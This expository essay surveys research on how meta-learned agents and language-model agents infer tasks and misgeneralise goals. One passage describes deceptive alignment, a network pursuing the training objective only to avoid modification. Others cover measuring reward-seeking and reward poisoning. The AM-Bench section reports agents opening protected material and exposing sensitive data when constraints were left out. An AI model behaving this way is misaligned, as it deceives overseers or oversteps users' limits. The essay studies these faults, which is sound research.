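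Varied training has fixed simpler cases. Shah and colleagues trained CoinRun agents with the coin placed at random in the last 20% of each level, and these agents found coins anywhere. In another of their games, the agent collects apples for reward and picks up shields to protect itself from monsters. Agents trained on 25-step episodes nearly always had monsters around, and in longer episodes they kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had practised without monsters, and they switched to apples almost exactly as agents trained on 200-step episodes did.

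The variety in training has to include partners that visit the spheres in the wrong order. The original training varied the partner's speed and how often it disappeared, but the partner never went to a wrong sphere on purpose. The agent could still learn and remember the route when up to 30% of the partner's movement was random noise, a kind of error it hadn't met in training. But a noisy partner still heads for the right spheres most of the time, so this tolerance doesn't help when the partner's order is wrong.

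Bad partners would also have to be common enough in training for the agent to learn not to follow them. An ideal agent needs to assign them only a tiny probability, but a network learns from their effect on its average return. Suppose that, on a normalised scale, following a good partner earns 1, following a bad one earns −1, and the best response to a bad one earns nearly 1. If 1% of partners are bad, an agent that always follows loses only about 0.02 on average. As Abdel Sadek and colleagues showed for mazes, training that stops within such a margin of the optimum may never correct the agent.

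In this world, an agent can check its partner just by following it, because the rewards arrive along the way. An agent without rewards at deployment, such as the robot chef in a customer's kitchen, would have to judge a guide by other evidence.

### Ten examples with the same gap

A prompt can mislead a language model in a similar way. Shah and colleagues gave ten worked examples to Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model from 2021. In each example, a person asks a computer to evaluate an expression with exactly two unknowns, such as j + o − 6. The computer asks for the value of each unknown in turn and then gives the answer.

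The researchers then tested expressions with zero to three unknowns, using 100 randomly generated prompts for each number of unknowns. They measured how likely the model was to continue with a question or an answer. With one or three unknowns, it generally asked for the values it needed and then answered. When there were no unknowns, it asked unnecessary questions. Given 6 + 2, for example, it asked what 6 was and answered 8 only after the user replied "6".

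The ten examples fit several rules:

- ask for each unknown, then answer;
- ask at least one question, then answer once everything is known;
- ask exactly two questions, then answer.

The model's behaviour with one and three unknowns rules out a fixed habit of asking two questions. Its behaviour with no unknowns fits the rule of asking at least once. More examples with two unknowns wouldn't distinguish the three rules, but a single example with none would.

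But the prompt also contained evidence for answering 6 + 2 immediately. It began by describing a computer that evaluates expressions with "zero or more unknown variables" and gives the value when all the variables are known. The model either gave this description too little weight against the pattern in the examples or didn't apply it to expressions with no unknowns, which none of the examples showed.

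Gopher's weights stayed fixed throughout, like those of a meta-learned agent, but it was trained to predict text. The example therefore shows that this kind of error doesn't depend on reward training. It provides little evidence about how common the error is, since Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples to produce such failures.

### Mistaking the data collector for the task

An agent trained on stored data can confuse the task with the behaviour of whoever collected the data. Suppose a simulated cheetah has to run at a target speed that differs between tasks. The logs for each task come from an agent that had already learned it, so a cheetah running at 3 metres per second in these logs usually has a target of 3. A network can therefore recognise the task from the speed alone and ignore the rewards. At deployment, the agent might start by running at 3 metres per second when the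 target is 1. The network may then infer a target of 3, even though the low rewards show that this is wrong.

In MDP ambiguity, it is impossible to tell from the logs alone whether they come from different tasks. The cheetah's logs don't have this problem because the rewards identify the target at almost any speed, but the network has learned to rely on an easier clue.

*Robust Task Representations for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Learning* (2022) measured the effect of misleading evidence by giving agents contexts collected by policies trained on other tasks. All the methods did worse with these contexts than with ones like those in training. On the cheetah tasks, two earlier methods, Offline PEARL and FOCAL, almost failed to infer the task. An encoder trained with the true task labels didn't get worse on these tasks, but the usual meta-RL setting doesn't provide them.

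Part of the problem is the training objective. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Scrutinize What We Ignore*, use an earlier result that divides the context X as Qian and colleagues do, into the collector's states and actions (X_b) and the next states and rewards (X_t). Let Z be the network's summary of the context, and let I be *mutual information*, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. FOCAL's objective is equivalent to maximising

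I(Z; X) = I(Z; X_t | X_b) + I(Z; X_b)

The last term is higher when the summary records how the collector behaved, whether or not this helps to identify the task. The 2022 paper's method, CORRO, maximises only I(Z; X_t | X_b), the information that the summary adds about the outcomes once the states and actions are known. With unfamiliar contexts, CORRO's performance also fell, but it outperformed Offline PEARL and FOCAL by a large margin.

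A network can make this mistake even if its inference is perfect for the logs. For one logged step, Bayes' rule gives

P(M | s, a, r, s′) ∝ p(M) × P(s, a | M) × P(r, s′ | s, a, M)

The factor P(s, a | M) is the probability that the collector for task M would be in state s and take action a. It is useful evidence about the task in the logs, because each collector had already learned its task. But it is misleading at deployment, because a new agent chooses its actions without knowing the task.

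For example, suppose the target is equally likely to be fast or slow. The collectors ran fast in 99% of the logged steps when the target was fast and in 1% when it was slow. The new agent runs fast, and its noisy rewards favour the slow target by 10 to 1. If the network treats the agent's speed as evidence of the target, as it was for the collectors, the odds are 99 to 10 in favour of the fast target, a probability of about 0.91. Using the rewards alone, it would give the slow target a probability of about 0.91.

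Ma, Zhong and Wang (2025), in *Behavior-agnostic Task Inference for Robust Offline In-context Reinforcement Learning*, argue that most offline methods are vulnerable to misleading evidence because they learn to approximate Bayesian inference for the training distribution. Their method, BATI, uses a model of the dynamics to choose the task representation that makes the observed outcomes most likely, rather than using a learned encoder to turn the context into a belief about the task. This choice depends only on what happened after each action, so the data collector's habits don't affect it. On simulated robots, BATI interpreted unfamiliar contexts well and outperformed other methods, even when the environment was very noisy.

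Choosing the most likely explanation leaves out the prior p(M) along with the collector's habits, so when the evidence is weak, the agent can't use the fact that some tasks are more common than others. A single best estimate also doesn't include a measure of uncertainty, which the agent needs to decide whether to test.

The data can also limit the method. Qian and colleagues note that sparse rewards and incomplete coverage provide little information about the task. If the cheetah earned a reward only within a narrow band around its target speed, a reward of zero at any one speed would be consistent with nearly every target, so it would rule out few of them. The model might also have to predict the reward for running fast when the target is slow, even though the logs for that task contain almost no fast running.

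*Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning with In-Distribution Online Adaptation* (2023) introduces IDAQ, a method that measures how uncertain the system is about new episodes and infers the task only from those that resemble the training data. A cheetah that ran fast for a low reward would presumably ignore that episode, because the logs contain hardly anything like it, and rely on a later one in which it ran slowly for a high reward. This keeps the network away from contexts it can't interpret, but it also discards a failed attempt that would have helped to rule out the fast target.

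### Evidence from before a change

Old evidence can also mislead an agent if the task has since changed. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) surveys agents that keep their memory while their tasks change. It calls evidence *stale* when it no longer fits the current task.

If an agent's prior assumes that the task stays the same, Bayes' rule multiplies the probabilities of all its observations, so an old observation counts as much as a new one. Suppose an agent has two levers, a good one that pays out 80% of the time and a bad one that pays out 20% of the time, and each is equally likely to be the good one at first. The agent pulls the left lever 20 times and gets 16 payouts. Each payout multiplies the odds that the left lever is good by four, and each failure divides them by four, so the odds become 4¹², or about 17 million to 1.

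The levers now swap payout rates. Out of every five pulls, the left lever pays about once and fails four times, which divides the odds that it is the better lever by 4³. The agent needs about 20 pulls to bring the odds back to even, as many as it took to build up the old evidence. In those 20 pulls it gets about 4 payouts instead of the 16 that the right lever would have given.

An agent that expects changes can recover much faster. Let b be its belief that the left lever is good, and let h be the probability that the levers swap between two pulls. Before each pull, the agent updates its belief to

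(1 − h) b + h (1 − b)

With h = 0.05, this belief can't exceed 0.95 no matter how often the left lever has given a reward, and two failures in a row bring it below 0.5. A good lever fails twice in a row 4% of the time, so this agent would sometimes abandon the good lever in a task where the levers never swap.

A meta-learned agent learns to adapt in a way that suits how its training tasks change, as the LSTM did when trained on coins with a changing bias. If each training task stays fixed for the whole adaptation period, as in RL², training does not reward the agent for discounting old evidence.

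Age alone doesn't make evidence stale. Run and Ding define the value of an item c in the context C by how much it improves the agent's decisions in the current task:

ν(c) = E [ Q(s, a | C) − Q(s, a | C without c) ]

Q is the expected return from the agent's action, given what is in the context. If ν(c) is negative, the agent would do better without that item. The early payouts from the left lever have a negative value after the swap, but they become useful again if the levers swap back. An agent that kept only its latest observations would then have to learn the payouts again. Run and Ding therefore recommend testing an agent's memory both on changes that require discarding old evidence and on changes that require recovering it.

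They also warn that average return can hide slow recovery. If the levers swap once in 1,000 pulls, the agent that assumes they never change loses about 12 of roughly 800 payouts, which hardly affects its average. Run and Ding propose measuring how long an agent takes after a change to reach a chosen fraction of the best possible return. Tests on new tasks don't measure this recovery time if the program clears the agent's memory before each task.

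A change in rewards may be especially hard for models trained to imitate successful histories, because the actions that earned high returns before the change can be the ones they should now avoid.

The agent followed both the partner that turned wrong halfway through an episode and the anti-expert, which was wrong from the start. Stale context could explain the first result, because 900 steps of good guidance could have outweighed the later penalties. But the agent followed the anti-expert without any earlier good guidance in the same episode, so such guidance isn't needed to explain its behaviour.

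### Telling the faults apart

A wrong prior, a wrong reading of the evidence and outdated evidence can all lead to the same mistake. Researchers can distinguish them by changing one part of the context and watching how the agent responds:

| Fault | Change to the context | Response that would identify the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong prior | Give equally strong evidence for a common training task and for the present task | The agent adapts to the common task but needs much more evidence for the present one, or never adapts |
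| Wrong reading | Keep the task the same and change something irrelevant, such as who collected the data | The agent infers a different task |
| Outdated evidence | Delete everything observed before the change | The agent soon adapts |

Researchers could record a fast run and a slow run of the cheetah in the same task. If the rewards in both runs identify the target speed, a sound procedure would infer the same target from each. A network that infers a faster target from the fast run is using the collector's speed as evidence.

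If the 20 pulls from before the swap were deleted, a single failure on the left lever would make the lever agent prefer the right one.

Deletion wouldn't help the agent that followed the anti-expert, because its context contained no good guidance to delete. The agent may or may not have had following as a goal, but its procedure didn't change its route in response to the penalties. Training didn't correct this because it included no bad partners. A researcher could test whether the agent treats every penalty as its own mistake by giving it the same penalties with a reliable partner and with an unreliable one. Identical responses would mean that it does.

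Adding an example without unknowns would test this for Gopher. If the model stopped asking needless questions, it had preferred the wrong rule among those that fitted the original examples. If it kept asking them, it was failing to use an example that showed which rule was right.

These tests show what is wrong with the agent's response, but the faults can share a cause. The lever agent gives old evidence too much weight because its prior rules out changes to the task. Deleting that evidence fixes the current mistake, but the agent will repeat it after the next swap unless its designers retrain it on tasks that change.

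## Whether the inferred task is the agent's own objective

An agent can infer the right task without having that task as its objective. It might complete the task only as a way of collecting reward, or it might pursue some other objective that happened to lead it to complete every training task.

### Three objectives on one circle

Take the agent on the circle again, trained with a red ball at the rewarded spot in every task. Its training fits at least three objectives:

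- *The inferred task.* The agent aims for whatever spot its context identifies as the goal, so its aim changes from task to task.
- *Observed reward.* The agent has the same aim in every task, a high number in its reward input, and infers the task because that helps.
- *A fixed proxy.* The agent aims for the red ball, whatever it has inferred about the task.

In training, all three objectives send the agent to the same place and earn the same return.

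At deployment, someone moves the ball after the first episode and leaves the reward where it was. An agent pursuing the ball goes to it in every later episode and earns nothing. An agent with either of the other objectives can return to the old spot. A single visit to the ball wouldn't show that the agent is pursuing the proxy, because it might have inferred that the reward moves with the ball. Repeated visits are better evidence, but an agent whose inference procedure can't learn from the missing rewards would also keep going to the ball, as the agent with the bad guide may have done.

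Separating the inferred task from observed reward requires a different change. Suppose a fault puts a 1 in the agent's reward input whenever it stands at the centre of the circle, although the task gives no reward there. An agent that pursues observed reward stays at the centre, while one that pursues the inferred task walks on to the goal, but only if it can tell that the reading is false. If rewards were always accurate in training, a 1 at the centre is evidence that the centre is the goal, so the second agent may stay there too. The two objectives can therefore produce the same behaviour, even under a fault, when reward is the agent's only evidence about its task. The behaviour differs more clearly if the agent has other evidence, such as an encoded goal or an instruction.

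### Objectives as descriptions of behaviour

Shah and colleagues define a goal by an agent's behaviour alone. Behaviour is *consistent with* a goal in a given setting if the agent performs well at that goal there without further tuning. Behaviour can be consistent with several goals at once, and the agent needn't represent any of them internally. By this definition, the agent on the circle had all three goals in training. When the ball moves, the agent keeps only the goals that are consistent with its new behaviour.

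They also distinguish three kinds of objective, which the robot chef can illustrate. The *ideal objective* is what the designers have in mind, a good dinner and an undamaged kitchen. The *design objective* is what they use to build the system, here a number calculated from the laboratory's sensors. The *revealed objective* is the one that best describes what the chef does.

A gap between the ideal and design objectives can lead to *specification gaming*, as when the chef covers the sensor that detects scratches. Goal misgeneralization involves a gap between the design and revealed objectives. Because Shah and colleagues define goals relative to a setting, the chef can have one revealed objective in the laboratory and another in a customer's kitchen.

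In meta-learning, the design objective is the average return over many tasks, each with its own reward function. An agent that pursues each task it infers and an agent that pursues observed reward can both score perfectly on this objective, so comparing their average returns won't distinguish them.

The behavioural definition is useful because it applies to systems that researchers can't inspect, and to a prompted language model as easily as to an RL agent. But researchers can't use it to tell which of several goals will survive a change until someone makes the change. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, add that an agent may fail because it lacks the skill rather than the goal, and that a system with the wrong goal may behave well when doing so serves its purposes.

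A high success rate can hide an agent's attraction to something other than its goal. In one experiment, GPT-OSS-20B, a language model, had to walk to a goal square on a grid that it could see in full. Some grids also contained a key that opened nothing. The model reached the goal in 98.9% of these runs, but it picked up the key in 17%, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. On other grids, two routes were equally short and one passed the key. The model collected the key in 67.3% of these runs, and it reached the goal slightly less often than on the same grids without a key (71.4% against 75.5%).

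### Objectives as parts of the mechanism

Other researchers look for goals inside the system. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues call a system an *optimizer* if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because it doesn't search for ways to do so.

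If training produces a network that does search, "Risks from Learned Optimization" calls the network's objective the *mesa-objective* and the training objective the *base objective*. The *behavioural objective* is the one an observer with a perfect method could recover from the network's behaviour. Even a brick has a behavioural objective in a trivial sense, so attributing an objective to a system is informative only if it helps predict what the system will do next.

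*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) defines goals more broadly. A policy plans towards *internally represented goals* if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to certain favoured outcomes. The paper's clearest example is PlaNet, an agent with separate learned models of its current state, the dynamics and the reward. PlaNet generates many sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead and estimates its total reward. If the reward model has learned to represent desirable outcomes, those outcomes are PlaNet's goals.

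Knowing the mechanism can help predict failures. If PlaNet's reward model is wrong, a better dynamics model could make matters worse, because the agent would plan more competently towards the wrong goal. Ngo and colleagues consider it an open question how far policies without a separate reward model plan similarly.

Hubinger and colleagues wrote that the work on meta-learned agents by Duan's and Wang's groups seemed closer to producing learned optimizers than any other existing research. But an agent can learn a new task quickly without searching through plans. *From memories to maps* (Fang and Rajan, 2025) examined a three-layer transformer that had learned to find hidden rewards in new mazes. The transformer received a record of earlier exploration and then chose moves. On a five-by-five grid, it often went straight to a reward that had appeared once in the record.

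The researchers could read the direction of the goal from the network's activations by its second layer. The network's choices got worse when they blocked that layer from using memories near the agent's position or near the goal, but it didn't need memories of the places in between. The network therefore seems to have computed where the agent and the goal were and moved the agent in that direction, rather than planning a route step by step.

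In mazes shaped like branching trees, the same kind of network used a different shortcut. Only 6 of the 127 positions required a left or right turn, so the network mostly moved back towards the root by default. It also marked the memories that lay on the path from the root to the reward, and used them when it had to turn.

This network represents where the goal is but doesn't seem to search for plans, so it probably isn't an optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense. The result shows that fast adaptation doesn't require planning. But the network learned by predicting optimal actions rather than by collecting reward, so an RL² agent could work differently.

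### Internalising a goal or modelling it

Hubinger and colleagues describe two ways a network can come to contain the base objective. In *internalisation*, training adjusts the weights until the network's own objective matches the base objective. In *modelling*, the network learns about the base objective, possibly from its input, and stores this as knowledge about the world, so it can represent the objective accurately without pursuing it.

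Shah and colleagues imagine a case that shows the difference. An AI system learns to schedule Alice's social life while she usually meets her friends in restaurants. Then a pandemic begins and she prefers video calls. If the system's goal is to book restaurants, it will keep doing so even if it knows what she prefers, and it may try to change her mind.

The distinction matters for a meta-learned agent because its weights are the same in every task and so can't contain the goal of the present one. The agent has to model that goal from its context, using a rule that its weights can contain for acting on the model. Hubinger and colleagues' base objective is the training objective as a whole, so applying their distinction to a single task is an extension.

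Hubinger and colleagues describe an objective that "points to" information in the network's model of the world. On the circle, an agent that pursues the inferred task has such an objective, which is to go wherever its model places the goal. An agent that pursues observed reward could have the same model but use it to predict its reward input. An agent that pursues the ball could also have this model but ignore it when choosing where to go.

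Better evidence can correct the agent's goal without retraining if its objective is to do whatever task it infers. An agent whose objective is to reach the ball would still walk to the ball after a hundred demonstrations of the correct goal, because the evidence would only make its model more accurate.

Modelling also allows a more serious failure, which Hubinger and colleagues call *deceptive alignment*. A network with a different objective might act on the base objective during training only to keep its own objective from being changed. They argue that the network would need an objective that extends across weight updates, a model of how training selects it, and an expectation that the threat of modification will end. A small maze agent has little opportunity to learn these things, but a system with access to text about AI training might learn them.

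A commenter on the essay *Does SGD Produce Deceptive Alignment* suggests a more benign possibility, in which the network's fixed objective is to learn the base objective at run time and follow it. The commenter concedes that training seems unlikely to produce this objective early on. It may be more likely in meta-RL, where, from the start of training, an agent earns little reward if it can't learn its task at run time. But training would equally reward an agent that learns what produces reward and then pursues the reward itself.

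### When behaviour fits two goals

The agent that learned to find yellow lines and later preferred a yellow gem to a red line is a problem for both views. On the behavioural view, the agent had two goals in training, one about colour and one about shape, and nothing in its behaviour there could single out one of them. On the internal view, its mechanism may already have favoured colour, but researchers would have to establish that.

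*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reproduced the result in a simpler environment that allowed extensive testing. It found that roughly one agent in 500 learned to solve the task in an unusual way. Inspecting only a few agents could therefore miss a mechanism that others with the same training have learned.

A network may also have no single objective. For example, a researcher who inferred the goal of Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agents from the critic's reward estimates would have mispredicted where the agents went.

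### When agents pursue a mixture

In *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, Dorn, Alex and Krueger (2023) trained agents in a simple environment where the designers could specify some goals explicitly but not others. The agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, and the researchers often couldn't explain the choice. They suggest that subtle features of the environment determine which goal an agent pursues, as if those features were an instruction, and call this *implicit goal conditioning*. For example, the agent on the circle might go to the ball when it is on the left and to the old spot when it is on the right.

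From the outside, this can look like task inference, because a feature of the agent's input selects the goal in both cases. It is task inference only if that feature was evidence about the task. If the reward in training had followed the ball more often when the ball was on the left, a sound inference procedure would use the ball's side. If the side had never mattered, the agent's choice would come from how its network happens to extrapolate.

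On the behavioural view, we can describe a mixture by assigning the agent a different goal in each setting, or one goal that blends several others. In the game with apples and monsters, Shah and colleagues describe a range of goals that fitted short training episodes, from always preferring shields to preferring them only when monsters were present. In longer episodes, the agent's behaviour fell between the two. But researchers can adjust a blend to fit almost any behaviour after the fact, so it needs to predict behaviour they haven't yet seen.

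Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether it can. They trained 108 maze agents to reach objects such as a red cross, some with one goal and others with two in succession. They then placed each agent in mazes with two objects, covering 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first over 100 episodes per pair. Their model gives every object a score for each agent, with

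P(A rather than B) = σ( score(A) − score(B) )

where σ is the logistic function, which turns a difference of 0 into a probability of 0.5 and a difference of 2 into about 0.88. After fitting the scores on three quarters of the data, they predicted which object the agent would choose more often in the remaining pairs. The predictions were right 89.73% of the time. The agents' preferences in unfamiliar mazes were therefore graded but fairly consistent, although nothing in training had required this.

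Goals from early training also persisted. An agent trained to reach one object and later trained on another still valued features of the first, even those the second lacked. When the two objects shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more and learned less about the second object's new features. Shape generally influenced choices more than colour, whereas Langosco and colleagues' agent had preferred colour, so which feature prevails seems to depend on the objects and training.

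These agents didn't have to infer a changing task, so their scores reflect preferences for fixed proxies. A meta-learned agent could have such preferences as well as an inferred task, and they might determine its choice when evidence about the task is weak.

Mixtures of goals also make an internal goal harder to find. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examined one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents and found that it pursued several goals depending on context. Some parts of the network tracked the position of the cheese, and the researchers could redirect the agent by intervening on the network without retraining it. The goal information was redundant and spread across the network, so no single part contained the agent's goal.

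### Transplanting a goal

Decoding information from a network shows only that the information is there. Kuo and colleagues warn that decoding measures correlation, and Mikulik and colleagues' simulation test had already shown that nearly ideal behaviour can come from memory states that don't match the ideal ones. To show that an agent uses a goal representation, researchers have to change the representation and see whether the agent's behaviour changes to match.

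In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a language model for programming, lists of two to four steps to implement, such as checking whether any word in a list is a palindrome. They found 122 attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text, whose output represented the next step regardless of the programming language.

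The researchers recorded these heads' output just before the model wrote a step in Python, then inserted that output while the model was working on a C++ program. The model then carried out at least a meaningful part of the Python step in up to 96% of cases, as judged by a second language model. The original model wrote the step in C++, so the inserted output specified what to do but not the exact text.

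The model seems to keep working out this goal as it writes, rather than forming it once and carrying it forward. A transformer can pass information from one token to the next through only a limited number of layers, and some steps take many tokens to write. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model keeps rereading the instructions, compares them with the code so far and works on what remains. Halfway through a step, they could make the model switch to a different step by changing what the 122 heads read from the instructions. This fits modelling better than internalisation, because the goal stays in the input and the network looks it up.

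Other parts of the network can apparently substitute for the 122 heads, because the model still implemented most steps correctly when the researchers stopped those heads from attending to the instructions. Its performance fell sharply only when they blocked a broader set of 250 heads. The experiment also doesn't show why the model follows instructions, since a model that pursued the stated task and one that followed instructions to get a high score could use the same heads.

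A transplanted goal may also be incomplete. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) replaced the internal state that reflected the instruction in π0.5, a model that controls a robot arm. The arm ended up nearer the new task's object in 109 of 200 runs, and in none of 200 control runs. But it never completed the new task, and it stopped completing the old one. The replaced state also contained visual information, so the arm may have failed because the model no longer had a current view of the scene.

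### Experiments that would separate the three

On the circle, researchers could combine changes to the environment with changes to the agent's memory. The table shows what each objective would lead a competent agent to do:

| Change | Inferred task | Observed reward | Red ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the ball and leave the reward in place | Returns to the rewarded spot | Returns to the rewarded spot | Goes to the ball |
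| Keep a different goal position in the agent's memory | Goes to that position | Goes to that position | Goes to the ball |
| Provide a reward reading that the agent knows is false | Goes to the goal | Goes to the false reading | Goes to the ball |

Changing the memory would require finding where the agent stores the goal. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) suggests that such edits can be precise. It replaced a transformer's belief about an agent with one from a different sequence, which moved the transformer's predictions about 98% of the way to those implied by the new belief. Partial replacements produced intermediate predictions. But on the circle, such an edit could only distinguish the ball from the other two objectives, because an agent that pursues observed reward also relies on its belief about where the goal is.

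The false reading is the important test of whether the agent pursues the inferred task or observed reward, but the agent must know that the reading is false without having learned in training whether to pursue it. The designers could put a faulty spot, marked by a blue light, only in early training episodes whose returns don't count. The agent would have to disregard the readings there to find the real goal in time for the episodes that do count. At test time, the researchers would put the blue light in a later episode and see whether the agent went to it. An agent that pursued observed reward might still avoid the light out of habit, so a visit would be more informative than avoidance.

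Corrupting the rewards alone is less informative about the agent's objective. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) notes that an adversary can influence an in-context RL agent by corrupting the rewards the agent observes after training. That could happen whether the agent's objective is the task it infers or the reward it collects, because false rewards change both.

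Corrupting the rewards is more informative when it makes no difference. *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* (2026) gave six language models records of earlier attempts with their rewards, on four benchmarks. Flipping, randomising or removing the rewards hardly changed how much the models improved, even with instructions to reason about rewards. The models evidently weren't pursuing the rewards in their context much, or using them much to infer the task.

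*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) comes closer to the false-reading test. It changes what a language model believes its grader prefers and compares this with what someone else, such as the user, wants. Behaviour that follows the grader is evidence that the model pursues reward rather than the user's task. The method detected reward-seeking at both an early and a late stage of the same RL training. The expected difference between the two stages appeared when the researchers trained the belief into the models' weights, but not when they put it in the prompt, most likely because the prompted models were reasoning about the test itself.

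## Language-model agents given incomplete instructions

A language model's weights stay fixed while it works, so it can adapt to a new task only through its context, as an RL² agent does. An agent built on such a model reads a request, calls tools such as a file reader or a web browser, and adds the results to its context until it stops. Its developers trained it on a wide range of tasks. In these respects it's a meta-learned agent, but nobody can write down the distribution of tasks it trained on, and it learns about the current task mostly from words instead of rewards.

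### What carries over from smaller agents

Some conclusions about small meta-RL agents also apply to language-model agents because they follow from the logic of inference. If two tasks fit the context equally well, the agent's preference for one of them must come from its training. If training never distinguished between two ways of handling a request, it could have produced an agent that uses either one.

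It's less clear that a language model's prior matches its training mix, because the argument for that match assumed a single objective, average return, over a single set of tasks. Language models first learn to predict text, and developers then train them on human feedback and on tasks with rewards. Each stage can change how a model acts on the same belief, as reward training did in the key-and-lock game. *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* also showed that we can't assume these models treat rewards as evidence.

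Words also work differently from rewards as evidence. For an instruction, Bayes' rule gives

P(task | words) ∝ P(task) × P(words | task)

where the last factor is the probability that a person who wanted this task would have put it in these words. What the person leaves out is evidence too, though often weak. Suppose 90% of users want an agent to stay out of their private records, but only 30% of those users think to say so, and the other users never mention the subject. After a request that doesn't mention private records, the probability that the user wants them left alone is 0.63/(0.63 + 0.10), or about 86%. The silence has hardly changed the odds, so a sensible agent would still leave the records alone.

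### An early test with two possible rules

*Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (2022) measured how well models identify the intended task when a prompt's instructions or examples fit more than one. This differs from a clear task with an ambiguous input, such as working out whose phone "her phone" is in a sentence about a nurse and a doctor.

The tests used sentences such as "The duck is in the canyon", which mentions both an animal and an outdoor location. A rule based on one of these features labelled each sentence X or Y. When models saw one example of each label and were not told the rule, either feature could explain the labels. Most models that answered in the right format scored about 50%, the score expected from guessing.

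People also had to guess on most rules, but they scored 100% when the rule depended on whether the sentence contained a negation. The researchers suggest this is because negation stands out to people. If so, people had a prior that happened to favour the right rule, and the models didn't share it.

More examples can settle the question. If the two features vary independently, each sentence after the first has an even chance of separating them, so only one case in 16 is still ambiguous after five sentences. Over 20 sentences, the best model, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback, significantly outperformed the human participants, but every model did considerably worse than an ideal Bayesian learner.

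The researchers then took a model that had no such feedback training and fine-tuned it on 272 ambiguous prompts from four of the six tasks. It caught up with the best model on the other two tasks. A control model trained on similar prompts in which only one feature varied didn't improve. Its training never required it to work out which feature mattered, so it didn't reward learning how.

### Missing goals and missing constraints

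In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied agents that carry out whole jobs with tools, such as transcribing audio, setting directory permissions or scheduling a meeting. Unlike labelling sentences, these jobs can have side effects. They adapted 48 tasks and wrote one complete and six incomplete versions of each. The incomplete versions blur or omit the goal (what to produce), the context (which sources and tools to use) or the constraints (what the agent may not do).

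The researchers tested five models (two from DeepSeek, two versions of GPT-5.6, and GLM-5.3) in each of four *harnesses*. A harness is the software that assembles a model's context and manages its use of tools. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 20,160 runs.

A run counts as complete if the agent does the required work, and as compliant if the agent breaks none of the original rules, including any that the incomplete request no longer mentions. Success requires both. The table gives the percentage of runs that met each standard:

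| Instructions | Complete | Compliant | Successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 |
| Missing goal | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 |
| Missing context | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 |
| Ambiguous constraints | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 |
| Missing constraints | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 |

Averaged over the ambiguous and missing versions, unclear goals lowered completion by 57.2 percentage points. Unclear constraints lowered completion by only 2.1 points but lowered compliance by 73.0 points. When the constraints were missing, agents finished slightly more often than with full instructions, but they broke a rule in every run they finished.

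A user is likely to notice when the instructions leave out the goal, because the agent usually fails to deliver what they wanted. In 80% of those runs, the agent neither finished the job nor broke a rule. If a constraint is missing instead, the user usually gets the file they wanted and has little reason to read the log of the agent's actions, which is the only place the violation appears.

A missing goal is easier for the agent to notice than a missing prohibition. One of the tasks supplies a text file and asks for the number of lines in it. If the instructions omit that request, the agent doesn't know what to do with the file, which interrupts its work. If they omit a ban on using a tool, the tool still works normally and no penalty appears in the context, so the agent gets no sign that it has done anything wrong.

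The agents behind the 4.7% figure had not been told the rules, so the figure doesn't show that they disobeyed instructions. In the scheduling task, the full request forbids the agent to open protected profiles and validation packets. The version without constraints drops this rule and tells the agent to use "any readiness or validation material that appears useful". Such an invitation is much stronger evidence of permission than silence, so agents might comply more often if the request only left out the rule.

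The ambiguous version of the same task forbids the agent to retrieve clearly secret material, but the tool's description presents the validation packet as something used to complete the submission. The agent can't see what the packet contains without opening it, which already breaks the rule. It therefore can't safely test a guess by acting on it, and would have to ask or leave the packet alone.

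Huang and colleagues examined one model and harness more closely on 33 tasks where the restricted tools were available in every version. The agent exposed sensitive data in none of 99 runs with full instructions, in 56 with ambiguous constraints and in 98 with missing constraints. Tool descriptions could also differ between versions, so the request may not explain the whole difference.

### One run says little about an agent's prior

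Agents were also inconsistent across attempts. With an ambiguous goal, the same model and harness succeeded at least once in three attempts on 39.7% of tasks, but all three times on only 10.8%. With full instructions, the figures were 85.0% and 67.0%. Some of this variation may come from agents guessing a different goal each time, so one run is weak evidence of which goal an agent generally favours.

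Success with full instructions didn't predict success with incomplete ones. The two GPT-5.6 models had the highest success rates with full instructions but ranked fourth and fifth of the five on average across the incomplete versions. Switching from one harness to another also raised the average success of a DeepSeek model by 8.6 points and lowered that of a GPT-5.6 model by 8.1. Because the harness determines what evidence the model receives, it is part of a language-model agent's inference procedure, along with the weights.

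### When a question is worth its cost

An agent that works for a person can often resolve ambiguity by asking. A question is worth asking if the agent expects to lose more by guessing than by asking. For example, suppose a user asks an agent to "clear out the old reports", and the agent is 95% sure which reports the user means. Answering a question would take the user two minutes. If the user could restore wrongly deleted files in ten minutes, guessing would waste half a minute on average, so the agent should go ahead. If the files could not be recovered and would take 16 hours to rewrite, guessing would waste 48 minutes on average. The agent should then ask unless it is more than 99.8% sure.

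A question is useless if every possible answer would lead to the same action. The agent also has to ask early enough, because asking about a validation packet after opening it can't undo the violation. Huang and colleagues therefore advise developers to make agents ask before taking any action that depends on the answer.

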